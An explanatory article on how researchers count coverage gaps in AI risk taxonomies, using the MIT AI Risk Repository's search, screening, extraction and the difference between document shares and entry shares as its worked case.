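# Measuring Coverage Gaps in AI Risk Taxonomies

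## What a coverage gap is and how it is counted

An AI risk taxonomy is a structured list, set out in one document, of the kinds of harm that artificial intelligence (AI) might cause. Universities, companies, governments and non-profit groups have written dozens of them, most since 2020, and many authors call them "frameworks". Some researchers now collect these taxonomies by a stated method and compare their contents in studies called meta-reviews. Among other things, they look for coverage gaps, which are categories of risk that few or no taxonomies contain, judged against a stated comparison list. They find these gaps by counting, and the result can change with what they decide to count.

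Taxonomies differ even in what they classify. *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous Artificial Intelligence*, a 2016 paper by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, sorts dangerous systems by when and how they became dangerous. The danger can arise before or after deployment, and it can arise in four ways: on purpose, by mistake, through the environment, or independently, meaning from inside the system itself. The combinations give eight pathways, lettered A to H. Using a language model to write fake news for political gain and using one to commit fraud both fall under Path B (on purpose, after deployment), because the scheme doesn't classify the resulting harm.

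*Taxonomy of Risks Posed by Language Models* (2022), by Laura Weidinger and colleagues, by contrast, lists harms. It groups 20 risks into six areas, including misinformation, malicious uses, and environmental and socioeconomic harms. The authors class ten of the risks as already observed and ten as anticipated. Fake news for political gain falls under a heading about cheaper and more effective disinformation, and fraud has its own heading.

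These two documents would give a reader very different ideas of what might go wrong with AI, which is one reason to count across many documents. Another is that documents use the same words differently. *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "privacy", which in one document refers to a model leaking sensitive information from its training data and in another to freedom from government surveillance. Psychologists call using one name for different things, or different names for one thing, the "jingle-jangle fallacy". A search of the taxonomies for the word "privacy" would count these two risks together and miss a document that described a data leak in other words.

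Peter Slattery, who leads the project, gave a more practical reason in an interview for the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *MIT Researchers Create an AI Risk Repository* (2024). He said that many people may consult one or two sources and believe they have the full picture, but still have "significant blind spots". He had also expected the risks in different documents to overlap more than they did.

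### The MIT AI Risk Repository

The best-known collection is the MIT AI Risk Repository, a public database that Slattery's team fills with risks taken from other people's taxonomies. The team works mainly at the MIT FutureTech research group and the University of Queensland. Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy, funded the work. The authors say it had no role in the design, analysis or reporting. They declare a potential conflict of interest because two of the ten authors are employees of Harmony Intelligence, a company that evaluates AI risks.

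The number of risks in the database has more than doubled since it opened. The first version had 777 risks from 43 documents (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, *The AI Risk Repository*, 2024). The team added 13 documents in December 2024, nine in April 2025 and nine in December 2025, for a total of 74, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025). The 2026 paper in *Patterns* covers the same 74 documents and counts 1,725 risks. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's overview page, *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, gives the figure as "over 1700". A smaller figure of 1,600 risks from 65 documents still appears in some places, including the initiative's *About Us* page, and matches the third version, of April 2025.

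Each of the 1,725 entries is one category or subcategory of risk from one document, kept close to the original wording and stored with its page number. If forty taxonomies list loss of privacy, they produce at least forty entries, so the database contains fewer different risks than entries.

The team sorts the entries with two coding schemes, which are sets of categories with definitions and rules. The Causal Taxonomy grew out of Yampolskiy's and records how a risk comes about, on three variables:

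- *Entity*: a human, an AI system, or other.
- *Intent*: intentional, unintentional, or other.
- *Timing*: before deployment, after deployment, or other.

"Other" covers mixed cases and cases where the source is unclear. Each entry gets exactly one value on each of the three variables, so there are 27 possible combinations. The most common combination, a human acting intentionally after deployment, accounts for 18% of all risks. Timing is the most lopsided variable, with 62% of risks arising after deployment and 13% before it.

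The Domain Taxonomy grew out of Weidinger's and records what the harm is. It has seven domains, divided into 24 subdomains. The two meanings of "privacy" fall in different domains, with leaked data in domain 2 and malicious surveillance in domain 4. The table lists shortened subdomain names, with figures from the supplement by Slattery and colleagues.

| Domain | Subdomains | Documents with at least one entry | Share of coded entries |
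| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Discrimination and toxicity | Unfair discrimination; toxic content; unequal performance across groups | 70% | 14% |
| 2. Privacy and security | Compromise of privacy; security vulnerabilities and attacks | 67% | 13% |
| 3. Misinformation | False or misleading information; pollution of the information ecosystem | 47% | 5% |
| 4. Malicious actors and misuse | Disinformation, surveillance and influence; cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm; fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 73% | 16% |
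| 5. Human-computer interaction | Overreliance and unsafe use; loss of human agency | 52% | 7% |
| 6. Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Power centralization; inequality and job quality; devaluation of human effort; competitive dynamics; governance failure; environmental harm | 77% | 19% |
| 7. AI system safety, failures and limitations | AI pursuing its own goals; dangerous capabilities; lack of capability or robustness; lack of transparency; AI welfare and rights; multi-agent risks | 78% | 26% |

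The coverage gaps are in subdomains. No whole domain looks badly neglected, since even misinformation appears in almost half of the documents. But the subdomain of AI welfare and rights, which concerns the treatment of AI systems that might be sentient, appears in only two documents (3%). Multi-agent risks, which come from AI systems interacting with one another, for instance by colluding or setting off a chain of failures, appear in five (7%). The median document covers 8 of the 24 subdomains, the narrowest cover one, and the widest covers 20.

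Slattery and colleagues take this to mean that existing taxonomies are mostly partial, and they ask for future ones to include more of the rarely listed risks. The first point is hard to dispute, but a document can also score low because its scope is deliberately narrow. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), by Lewis Hammond and colleagues, is one of the two documents that cover a single subdomain, and it is plainly meant to cover only multi-agent risks.

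### Coverage tables and the two kinds of share

Figures such as "3% of documents" come from a coverage table, which has a row for each document and a column for each category. A mark shows that the document contains at least one entry in that category. In Slattery and colleagues' table, Yampolskiy's row has four marks out of a possible 24, and the row for Weidinger's 2022 taxonomy has 13. The only column marked in both rows is the one for fraud, scams and targeted manipulation.

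Two different percentages describe how common a category is. The document share ignores how much a document has on the subject:

Document share = 100 × (documents with at least one entry in the category) ÷ (all documents in the table)

The entry share ignores which document an entry came from:

Entry share = 100 × (entries in the category) ÷ (all coded entries)

Both denominators are smaller than the repository's headline totals. The document share is calculated from 72 of the 74 documents, because the other two contain no risks that the team could code. The entry share uses the 1,506 of 1,725 entries that were specific enough, and close enough to the team's definition of a risk, to be placed in the Domain Taxonomy.

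An invented example with four documents and four categories shows how the two shares can differ. Each cell contains the number of entries, and any number above zero counts as a mark.

| | Privacy | Misuse | Job losses | Multi-agent | All entries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Document A | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| Document B | 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 7 |
| Document C | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Document D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
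| Total entries | 6 | 6 | 3 | 5 | 20 |
| Document share | 75% | 50% | 75% | 25% | |
| Entry share | 30% | 30% | 15% | 25% | |

Job losses appear in three of the four documents, so their document share is 3 ÷ 4, or 75%, tied with privacy for the highest. But each of those documents has only one entry on job losses, so their entry share is 3 ÷ 20, or 15%, the lowest in the table. Multi-agent risks have the lowest document share because only document D covers them, but D has five entries on them, so their entry share is 5 ÷ 20, or 25%. The most neglected category is therefore multi-agent risks by document share and job losses by entry share.

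The same thing happens in the real data. Multi-agent risks have a document share of 7% and an entry share of 3%. For competitive dynamics, the risk that developers or states race each other and cut corners on safety, the figures are 21% and 1%. Competitive dynamics appears in about three times as many documents as multi-agent risks but has fewer entries.

The document share is the better measure for a claim about coverage, because such a claim is about how many taxonomies contain a category. It is also less sensitive to style. If document D had one broad item in place of its five narrow ones, it would cover the same ground, but the table would have 16 entries and the entry share of multi-agent risks would drop from 25% to about 6%. The document share would stay at 25%. However, the entry share gives some sense of depth, while the document share counts both a passing mention and a whole chapter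 as one mark.

### What a gap is measured against

A table can have an empty cell only for a category that has a column. The invented table has no column for environmental harm, so a reader cannot tell from it whether the four documents discuss the subject. Identifying a coverage gap therefore requires a comparison list, the set of categories that a document or a collection might have covered.

Measured coverage depends heavily on how detailed that list is. The average document covers 67% of the repository's seven domains, but the median document covers only a third of its 24 subdomains. Thilo Hagendorff's 2024 review of the ethics of generative AI covers all seven domains but only 14 of the subdomains. The claim that a typical taxonomy covers a third of the risks therefore depends on the list as well as the taxonomies, and the figure would probably be lower still with 50 subdomains.

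The count also depends on where the list of categories came from. Slattery and colleagues built theirs from the documents in the collection, adding and changing categories until the relevant entries fit. Every subdomain therefore appears in at least one document, so the lowest document share the table can show is one in 72, or 1.4%. AI welfare appears in two documents, one more than the minimum.

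The repository's gaps are therefore categories that are rare within the collection, where somebody has described the risk but most other authors have left it out. A risk that is missing from the collection altogether has no column in the table, and so no percentage, however serious it may be. Multi-agent risks also had no column in the 2024 version, which had 23 subdomains, so readers could not have learned from that table that these risks were rarely covered. To find a category that is missing entirely, a researcher has to check the collection against a list from elsewhere, such as accident records.

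Researchers usually count coverage gaps in the following order, though some steps overlap. They first choose the documents, which fixes the rows of the table and the denominator of every document share. Next they extract the risks and decide what counts as one entry. They build the categories that will form the columns, code each entry into a category, and check whether a second person working separately would choose the same one. They then look for double counting, where documents or entries that repeat one source are treated as independent, because a copied list adds marks to the table without adding an independent opinion. After calculating the shares, they compare the result with other reviews and search outside the taxonomies for hazards that none of the documents contain.

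## Choosing which taxonomies to count

The choice of documents affects every percentage in the coverage table. In April 2024, Slattery and colleagues registered a protocol (a review plan published in advance) for the MIT repository. They then searched databases for documents, and after that followed citations and asked experts.

### The database search

The team ran its search on 4 April 2024 in Scopus, a database of abstracts from academic publications, and on several preprint servers, which host papers that have not gone through peer review. A record had to be in English and contain at least one term from each of three groups in its title, abstract or keywords:

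- *The technology*: "artificial intelligence", "AI", "artificial general intelligence" or "AGI".
- *The type of document*: "framework", "review" or any word beginning with "taxonom".
- *The danger*: "risk", "harm" or "hazard".

The third group could create a coverage gap by itself. Philosophers who write about the treatment of AI systems may prefer words such as "moral status", "rights" or "suffering", and the search would have missed a paper with only those words in its abstract. The team found Yampolskiy's taxonomy, the basis of the Causal Taxonomy, through citations rather than in the databases, possibly for a similar reason. Its title contains "taxonomy" and "artificial intelligence", but it has "dangerous" where the search required "risk", "harm" or "hazard". Several other documents found through citations have "ethics", "challenges" or "alignment" in their titles.

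The team's list of search terms includes "overview", but the search string they give does not. This may be why the search missed *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues. The team added the paper only because an expert suggested it, and it is one of the 20 most cited documents in the collection.

### Screening and the stopping rules

The databases returned 13,171 records. To avoid reading them all, the team used ASReview, an open-source screening program. Slattery and colleagues report that two screeners first compared their judgments on 23 records and agreed on 21. Each then marked a random 1% of the records as relevant or irrelevant, 264 in total. The program learned from these decisions to estimate how likely each remaining record was to be relevant. It showed the screener the most likely one next and updated its ranking as the screener continued.

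Screeners who work this way need a rule for when to stop. The team followed one from Boetje and van de Schoot (2024), in *The SAFE procedure*, which tells screeners to continue until four conditions hold:

1. They have found all the "key papers", a few relevant documents that they knew about beforehand.
2. They have read at least twice as many records as they estimate to be relevant.
3. They have read more than 10% of all the records.
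4. The last 50 records contained nothing relevant.

The aim is to find 95% of the relevant records among those the search returned. Relevant documents that the search string missed don't count against this target.

The team met the last three conditions but not the first. Three of its four key papers had appeared, but the fourth was several thousand places further down the ranking. Slattery and colleagues attribute this to a bug in the model. This simple model judges a record by the words it contains, giving more weight to unusual words. The screeners then switched to a neural network that uses a representation of each sentence's meaning, a step the SAFE procedure includes in any case. Both screeners found the missing paper within the first two records. They continued until they had seen 50 irrelevant records in a row, then used the first type of model again to check for records they had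 wrongly rejected.

The check worked only because the team knew which paper to look for. The four key papers were Weidinger's 2022 taxonomy, a review of risks from artificial general intelligence, a paper on the sources of risk in AI systems, and a taxonomy of risks to society as a whole. None is mainly about AI welfare or multi-agent risks, so the first condition could not have revealed whether a document on either subject was also thousands of places down the ranking.

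Slattery and colleagues count 17,288 records across both stages. They screened 7,945, and the stopping rules excluded the other 9,343 unread. The screened total includes about 4,100 records from citations and experts, which one author checked without ASReview. By subtraction, the two screeners read only about 3,800 of the 13,171 database records, or 29%.

How safe it was to leave the remaining records unread depends almost entirely on how well the program ranked them. If one in every 200 unread records were relevant, the search would have missed about 47 documents, more than the first version of the repository contained. A random run of 50 of those records would still have a 78% chance (0.995⁵⁰) of containing no relevant ones. A run of 50 irrelevant records is therefore weak evidence that few relevant ones remain if the ranking is no better than chance. It is strong evidence only if the program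 reliably puts relevant records first, and the program had just misplaced one of four known cases. The second model and the final check make a large loss less likely but do not rule it out.

After this step the team had 91 documents to read in full, and it kept 43. One person made these decisions. A second person repeated about nine of them (10%) and agreed every time. Two people who disagree on one document in five would still agree on all nine about 13% of the time.

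### Where the 74 documents came from

The supplement by Slattery and colleagues gives the source of every document, and the documents are numbered in the order they were added, so readers can split the totals by version.

| Version | Database search | Citations | Expert and public suggestions | Total added |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| August 2024 | 21 | 13 | 9 | 43 |
| December 2024 | 0 | 0 | 13 | 13 |
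| April 2025 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| December 2025 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| All versions | 21 | 13 | 40 | 74 |

The systematic database search, the part of the method that another team could repeat, supplied 28% of the 74 documents, while suggestions supplied 54%. Some of that difference arose because the search took place in April 2024 and could not find documents from 2025. But the search also found only 19 of the 42 documents from 2023 or earlier. The team found nine more through citations and the other 14 through suggestions. Some of these 14 are government and non-profit reports, which academic databases often don't hold, but others are ordinary academic papers, such as a 2018 review of research on the safety of artificial general intelligence.

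A search can miss more than half of the eligible documents without distorting the shares if the documents it misses resemble those it finds. Here the two groups seem to differ somewhat. Eight of the 40 documents that experts suggested have "frontier", "advanced" or "AGI" in their titles, compared with one of the 21 from the databases (which spells out "Artificial General Intelligence"). The numbers are small, but they suggest that the experts' choices lean toward the most capable systems.

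Since the first version, the collection has grown only through recommendations, which come from authors of included documents, other experts and a public form on the website. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Updates* (2024), at least one reviewer screens each submission against the published criteria, and the team keeps a public record of what it accepts and rejects. Between May 2024 and March 2025, the team received 44 recommendations and accepted 22. Between March and December 2025, it received 78 and accepted nine, so the acceptance rate fell from 50% to 12%.

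The fall could mean that few eligible taxonomies remain outside the collection, that the project attracted more unsuitable suggestions as it became better known, or that the reviewers became stricter. The totals fit all three explanations. They don't show that the collection is nearly complete, because people can recommend only documents they know, and only if they also know about the repository.

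Some of the later additions also come from people close to the project. Risto Uuk, one of the repository's authors, is the first author of *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2025), and Slattery is a coauthor. Stephen Casper, another of the repository's authors, coauthored *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024). Both documents are plausible choices, but a subject whose specialists have no contact with the team is less likely to enter the repository this way.

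A new database search would help, but the team has not announced one. As of August 2026, the MIT AI Risk Initiative still listed the December 2025 update as its latest. Without a new search, a taxonomy that appeared after 4 April 2024 can enter the collection only if somebody recommends it.

### What the exclusion criteria remove

To be eligible, a document had to propose a structured classification of AI risks that occur in more than one place and industry. The table lists the main exclusion criteria. The middle column gives the team's reasons, and the last column is an inference about which hazards each criterion tends to remove.

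| Excluded documents | The team's reason | Hazards likely to disappear |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Those on a single sector or location | The aim was a broad classification | Failures specific to one setting, such as errors in medical diagnosis or a country's welfare system |
| Those on a single category of risk (added after registration) | To keep only the most relevant documents | Subjects with a specialist literature that few general authors mention, such as AI welfare |
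| Those on sources of risk in the abstract, or on how to assess risk (added after registration) | To keep only the most relevant documents | Causes inside organizations, such as poor safety culture or weak incentives to report faults |
| Those on one very specific AI tool | The aim was a broad classification | Faults of a particular product that nobody has yet described in general terms |
| Those not in English | The cost of finding and translating them | Harms tied to other languages, legal systems and labor markets |
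| Theses, book chapters, commentaries, editorials and protocols | Pilot searches suggested much more screening for few extra relevant documents | New or speculative hazards that authors first raise in an essay or book |
| Those that only cite or discuss existing taxonomies | To take each risk from its original source | Hazards that an author adds in passing while discussing someone else's list |
| Those on the effects of AI that name no specific risks | The subject was the classification of risks | Slow or diffuse changes that are hard to state as a single risk |

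Some of these losses affect a claim about coverage gaps more than others. Excluding documents that only repeat an existing taxonomy probably makes the count more accurate, because it prevents some double counting. Excluding book chapters is harder to judge. The pilot searches found few relevant chapters, which supports excluding them to save work, but those few could still make up a large part of the writing on one unusual subject.

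The single-category criterion has the clearest effect, because it excludes any paper that covers only AI welfare, however detailed. Slattery and colleagues cite *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), by Robert Long and colleagues, when they argue that AI welfare deserves attention, but that report is not among the 74 documents. The 3% figure for AI welfare therefore measures how often mostly broad taxonomies include the subject. It does not depend on how many papers specialists have written on AI welfare alone.

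The team treated multi-agent risks differently. The report by Hammond and colleagues covers only multi-agent risks, so the same criterion, read literally, excludes it. The team still added it in April 2025, after an expert suggested it, in the same version that introduced the multi-agent subdomain. The report is one of only five documents behind the 7% figure.

Hammond and colleagues' report could reasonably pass as a broad classification, because multi-agent risks take several forms and can arise in any industry. But the same is true of unfair decision-making, and Slattery and colleagues use a document about different types of unfair decision-making as their example of a topic that is too narrow. The argument for including the multi-agent report would also admit many papers on discrimination, and a paper that classified the ways of mistreating a sentient AI system. Slattery and colleagues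 present both AI welfare and multi-agent risks as rarely covered, but they didn't treat specialist work on the two topics the same way when calculating the percentages.

Hammond and colleagues' report is one of several borderline cases. *Harm to Nonhuman Animals from AI* (2023), by Coghlan and Parker, covers only animals. *Generative AI Misuse* (2024), by Nahema Marchal and colleagues, covers deliberate misuse but not accidental harm. A 2023 report by the AI Verify Foundation in Singapore is limited to one sector because it concerns a model for predicting credit risk. It was also one of the two documents with no risks that the team could code. Experts suggested all of these. They may have been included because a reviewer who gets a single recommended document asks whether it would be useful, while a screener with thousands of records applies the criteria more mechanically.

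Both criteria that the team added after registration are relevant to these cases. Reviewers often change a protocol when they discover during screening that a rule lets in too much, and Slattery and colleagues disclose the change. But readers can no longer assume that the team set the boundary without knowing which papers it would include or exclude. That matters here because one of the late additions concerns specialist papers, and a finding about neglected subjects is especially sensitive to whether those are included.

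### Who wrote the documents, and when

Slattery and colleagues recorded the country of each document's corresponding author. The United States has 22 documents, the United Kingdom 14, China 11 and Germany 8, together making up 74% of the collection. Brazil is the only Latin American country on the list, and no African country appears. A category may therefore have a low document share because authors in these four countries seldom write about it. The language rule probably contributes to this pattern, though the 11 documents from China show that work from outside English-speaking countries is included when it is published in English.

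By affiliation, 40 documents come from universities, 15 from industry and 18 from governments, international organizations and non-governmental groups. These add up to 73 because one document has two institutions of different types and is counted twice. The most common affiliation is Google DeepMind, with six documents. Three of those have Weidinger as first author and overlap in content, so including all three could count the same material more than once. Most other leading AI developers have no document of their own in the collection, although OpenAI and Anthropic employees coauthored one of the DeepMind papers.

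The documents are recent, with 93% published after 2020. According to the dates in the supplement, 58 of the 74 appeared from 2023 to 2025, and none in 2026. In the April 2025 version, 35 documents specified the type of AI they examined, and 20 of those chose large language models or generative AI. An author thinking about one chatbot and its user has little reason to mention risks from many AI systems interacting. The low share for multi-agent risks may partly reflect the state of AI when most of these documents were written.

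The documents in the collection also differ in method. Only 12 define risk explicitly. Seven are systematic reviews, 20 are narrative surveys of the literature, and 32 don't describe their method in any detail. A category's absence from a systematic review is better evidence of neglect than its absence from a list compiled by an unexplained method, but the document share gives both the same weight.

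### Strict or broad criteria

The main argument for strict criteria is comparability. If every document in the table tries to cover the risks of AI in general, an empty cell is informative, because the author had a reason to consider the category and left it out. Readers learn almost nothing from an empty cell in the row for a paper on animals. Adding many specialist papers would also lower nearly every category's share of documents, except for the categories those papers are about, so the shares would partly reflect which specialties publish the most lists.

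The other argument is workload. The team screened 7,945 records to find the 43 documents in the first version, or about one in 185, and someone then has to extract and code the risks in each new document. A project that accepted every paper on algorithmic discrimination or medical AI might never finish, which would leave other gaps in its collection.

The case for broad inclusion criteria is strong when the claim is about how much attention a subject receives in general. If a review excludes specialist papers and then reports that a specialist subject is rare, the exclusion partly explains the result. Broad criteria also help reviewers find categories that nobody would otherwise think of, since specialists tend to describe a new hazard before it appears in general taxonomies.

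Much of the disagreement goes away once the claim is precise. Strict inclusion criteria are appropriate for testing whether few general taxonomies include AI welfare, a claim the repository supports fairly well. Testing whether researchers neglect AI welfare would require a search of the specialist literature, which the repository was not designed to provide. Reviewers could also keep two collections, using general taxonomies to calculate the share that cover each risk and specialist documents only to extend the list of categories. Hammond and colleagues' report would then have justified adding a category for multi-agent risks without being counted as a taxonomy that covers it.

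### What a protocol should fix in advance

Most of these choices are easy to defend if a team makes them before it knows which categories will turn out to be rare. A protocol for counting coverage gaps should settle at least the following:

- *The claim and the boundary.* The protocol should state whether the finding will be about general taxonomies or about all writing on AI risk. It should also give decisions on a few borderline documents, such as a report on one category that has many subtypes.
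- *The search terms.* The team should test them on known documents from every subject that it might later call neglected, including documents that never use the word "risk".
- *The key papers.* They should differ in subject and vocabulary, so that the first stopping condition tests more than the program's ability to find typical documents.
- *The stopping rule.* Reviews in other fields already fix this beforehand. *Health Care Professionals' Perspectives on Conversational Mental Health Chatbots* commits its screeners to the SAFE procedure while the work is still at the protocol stage, and *Changing organizational culture in community sport* set stopping criteria for each of its four phases. A protocol should also say what happens if one condition fails.
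- *A test of the unread records.* Two people could read a random sample of the records that the program never showed them. A sample of 600 with no relevant document would put the rate among the unread records below about 0.5%, with 95% confidence. Another option is to run ASReview on records that people have already screened by hand, as *Performance of Two AI Approaches in ASReview Compared With Manual Screening* did with literature on dementia care.
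- *Recommended documents.* Two people should screen them under the same criteria as everything else, without knowing who suggested them, and the published table should mark how each document entered.
- *The next search.* A public database that keeps growing needs a date for repeating the search, or its newer documents will increasingly reflect who knows the team.
- *Changes to the criteria.* If the team has to add a criterion later, it should list the documents that the new rule removes and give the document shares both with and without them.

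## Extracting risks and choosing the unit to count

After choosing the documents, reviewers must decide which passages describe a risk and where one risk ends and the next begins. These decisions mainly affect the entry share, but they can also change the document share.

### From a document to its entries

Five members of the repository team extracted risks into a shared spreadsheet template. Slattery and colleagues list its main fields as the document's title, abstract, author, year and outlet, the names and descriptions of the risk category and subcategory, and a page number. The team revised the template over several rounds of trials on randomly chosen documents. The rule of staying close to the original wording comes from grounded theory, a social research method that builds categories from the material instead of starting with the researcher's own. If an author treats two similar problems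 as separate risks, the database has two entries.

The rule limits the influence of the extractor's opinions, but it makes the count depend on how finely each author divides a subject. Weidinger's 2022 taxonomy yields six entries if a reviewer records only the areas, 20 if they record only the individual risks, and 26 if they record both. Misinformation is one of the six areas but contains only two of the 20 risks, so it makes up 17%, 10% or 12% of the entries, respectively.

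The level also affects the marks in the coverage table. The team assigns each entry to a single subdomain, so six broad entries could produce at most six marks, while Weidinger's taxonomy has 13 marks. A document with only broad headings can lose marks for risks that its author discusses under them.

In very detailed taxonomies, by contrast, extra categories add many entries but few marks. The MIT AI Risk Initiative describes two documents from its December 2024 update. *Governing General Purpose AI* (2023), by Maham and Küspert, has three categories with three risks in each. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded* (2024), by Zeng and colleagues, has more than 300 categories drawn from government regulations and company policies. Yet the first has marks for nine subdomains and the second for 11.

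The team cannot have recorded every category in Zeng's taxonomy as a separate entry, because the update added only about 300 entries from 13 documents. The taxonomy has four levels and the template has fields for two, so the extractor probably stopped at the upper levels. Recording every category would have roughly doubled the update and given a larger share of entries to the subjects that Zeng and colleagues divide most finely. Slattery and colleagues give no rule for taxonomies with more than two levels.

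The average number of entries per document also varies a lot between updates. The table uses the approximate totals from the MIT AI Risk Initiative.

| Version | Documents added | Entries added | Entries per document |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| August 2024 | 43 | about 770 | 18 |
| December 2024 | 13 | about 300 | 23 |
| April 2025 | 9 | about 600 | 67 |
| December 2025 | 9 | about 200 | 22 |

The additions sum to about 1,870, 8% more than the 1,725 in the 2026 paper, so they are only a rough guide. Even so, the nine documents from April 2025 supplied about a third of the entries, though they make up only 12% of the collection. Three of the five documents that cover multi-agent risks also came from that update.

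Nobody has measured whether two extractors would produce the same entries from the same document. The team members worked individually and met to resolve difficulties. Since the second version, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, a single author has extracted and coded the risks for updates, consulting the team about unclear cases. Someone who already knows the 24 subdomains might unintentionally divide a passage along their boundaries. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that having two people do both steps would reduce bias and error. Even a small trial, with two people extracting risks from the same ten documents and comparing their totals, would give readers some idea of how stable the entry shares are.

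### Entries that the team could not code

The team coded 1,480 entries in the Causal Taxonomy and 1,506 in the Domain Taxonomy. For the Causal Taxonomy, Slattery and colleagues report that another 136 entries had too little information and 87 did not meet their definition of a risk. Together with the coded entries, these account for 1,703 of the 1,725 entries, which leaves 22 unexplained.

PromptRiskDB, a website that reproduces rows from the database, includes an entry that is not a risk. The entry has the category "Dimension - Entity" and the subcategory "AI", and its text explains that a human, an AI system or both together may trigger a risk. This is a way of sorting risks, much like the Entity variable in the Causal Taxonomy, and the row is labeled "Excluded".

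Other entries describe a risk too broadly to identify the harm. In the 2024 version of their report, Slattery and colleagues give "Diffusion of responsibility" and "Humans create dangerous AI by mistake" as examples of categories that do not correspond to narrower ones. A developer's mistake could lead to discrimination, a data leak or a weapon.

Some entries are specific enough to assign to one of the seven domains but not to a subdomain. A 2023 paper by Kilian and colleagues on high-level AI is marked for malicious actors and socioeconomic harm in the table of domains, but for none of the nine subdomains within them. Four more documents have a domain mark and no matching subdomain mark. Vague writing can therefore make a subdomain look rarer than it is.

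Only the AI Verify Foundation's report and Sharma's 2024 paper on the benefits and concerns of AI have no codable entries.

The 219 entries missing from the Domain Taxonomy are a small part of the database, but they could noticeably change the share of a rare category. If five more documents each contained one vague entry that was actually about AI systems interacting, the share of documents that mention multi-agent risks would double from 7% to 14%. There is no particular reason to think the missing entries are about this subject. A team could check by publishing them as a separate list, with the reason for each exclusion.

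### Sources, hazards and harms in one list

Many documents also put different stages of the same problem in one list. *Risk Taxonomy, Mitigation, and Assessment Benchmarks of Large Language Model Systems* (2024), by Cui and colleagues, lists noisy training data, weaknesses in the software used to build a model, and leaks of personal information. Noisy training data is a source of risk because it can cause a model to give wrong answers. A software weakness is a hazard, a condition that an attacker could exploit. A leak of personal information, such as somebody's medical record, is a harm.

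Mixing these stages can inflate a category. In describing the subdomain of false or misleading information, Slattery and colleagues cite Cui and colleagues for three of its causes: noisy training data, randomness in how a model selects words, and training that encourages it to flatter users. An author who lists these causes separately adds three entries to the subdomain, while one who writes only "false information" adds one, even though both are concerned about the same wrong answer.

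Clear definitions would help, but even the 12 documents that define risk define it differently. Seven combine the probability of an event or harm with its severity. Two define risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, and two define it as a bad outcome. The remaining one, by Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), multiplies hazard by exposure and vulnerability, so a hazard is only one part of a risk. The repository team used a broader definition from the Society for Risk Analysis, which calls risk the possibility of an unfortunate occurrence. That definition suits a collection of very different documents, but it counts sources, hazards and harms as risks.

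Extraction also loses information that these definitions treat as essential. Slattery and colleagues could not record how likely or severe each risk is, or how risks interact. An entry about profanity therefore adds as much to the total as an entry about a biological weapon.

### Why the two shares rank risks differently

The 24 subdomains rank quite differently by entry share than by document share. The table uses the shares in the supplement by Slattery and colleagues. The last column contains estimates based on their published percentages.

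| Subdomain | Entry share and rank | Document share and rank | Entries per document that covers it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Toxic content | 8%, joint 1st | 33%, joint 14th | about 5 |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 5%, joint 7th | 60%, 2nd | about 2 |
| False or misleading information | 3%, joint 16th | 37%, joint 10th | about 2 |
| Multi-agent risks | 3%, joint 16th | 7%, 23rd | about 10 |
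| Competitive dynamics | 1%, joint 21st | 21%, 20th | 1 to 2 |
| AI welfare and rights | below 1%, 24th | 3%, 24th | 1 to 2 |

AI welfare comes last on both measures. The finding about multi-agent risks is much less secure, because they have the same share of entries as false or misleading information, which few people would call neglected. Each has about 50 entries, but those on false information come from 27 documents and those on multi-agent risks come from five.

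Multi-agent risks have so many entries per document partly because of the report by Hammond and colleagues. It describes three ways groups of AI systems can fail: by not coordinating, by coming into conflict, or by colluding when they shouldn't. It also describes seven factors that contribute to these failures, such as unequal access to information and pressures that reward harmful behavior. Together these make ten headings in one subdomain, not counting subheadings.

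Competitive dynamics usually gets one heading in a much longer list. A race between developers is mainly a cause of other problems, such as the release of an unsafe system, so an author has little need to divide it into types. About 15 documents cover competitive dynamics, but together they have only about 20 entries on it.

Toxic content is common among the entries because some authors write lists for testing language models. At least five of the 24 documents that cover it present or catalog such tests, including two versions of a safety benchmark from the industry group MLCommons. A tester needs separate questions for hate speech, violence and sexual material, because a model may refuse one and produce another, so each becomes a separate category. General taxonomies tend to treat cyberattacks and weapons more briefly. Weidinger's 2022 taxonomy, for instance, has one item on help with writing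 code for cyberattacks and no separate item on weapons.

The two measures can also show different trends. Between the 2024 and 2026 versions, the document share of competitive dynamics rose from 12% to 21%, but its entry share stayed at 1%. Toxic content went from 34% to 33% of documents and from 6% to 8% of entries. Someone who looked only at entry shares would conclude that authors had become more interested in toxic content but not in races between developers.

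These differences arise because the measures estimate different probabilities. The document share estimates the chance that a taxonomy picked at random from the collection includes a given risk. The entry share estimates the chance that a randomly chosen row of the database describes that risk, which is useful for someone who wants to know what the database contains.

Mixing units can exaggerate a gap. An article by MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy compared the share of documents that covered AI system safety (76%) with the share of risks that concerned AI welfare (less than 1%). At the time, AI welfare appeared in 2% of documents. The gap is still large when both topics are counted by document, but part of it comes from comparing a whole domain with a single subdomain.

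### Other units and weights

One alternative keeps the information about how much of a document concerns each risk, but gives every document the same total weight:

Equal-weight share = 100 × the average, over all documents, of (entries in the category ÷ all coded entries in that document)

If every document gets equal weight, one with 200 entries has no more influence than one with ten. A subject's share then estimates how much of a typical taxonomy it occupies, but a narrow document puts its whole weight on one subject. If each document's entries were spread evenly across the subdomains it covers, the marks in the coverage table would give competitive dynamics an equal-weight share of about 2.4%, multi-agent risks 1.8% and AI welfare 0.2%. Hammond and colleagues' report would supply about three quarters of the figure for multi-agent risks, and without it the share would be only 0.4%. Equal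 weighting solves the problem of very long lists but makes the choice of documents more important.

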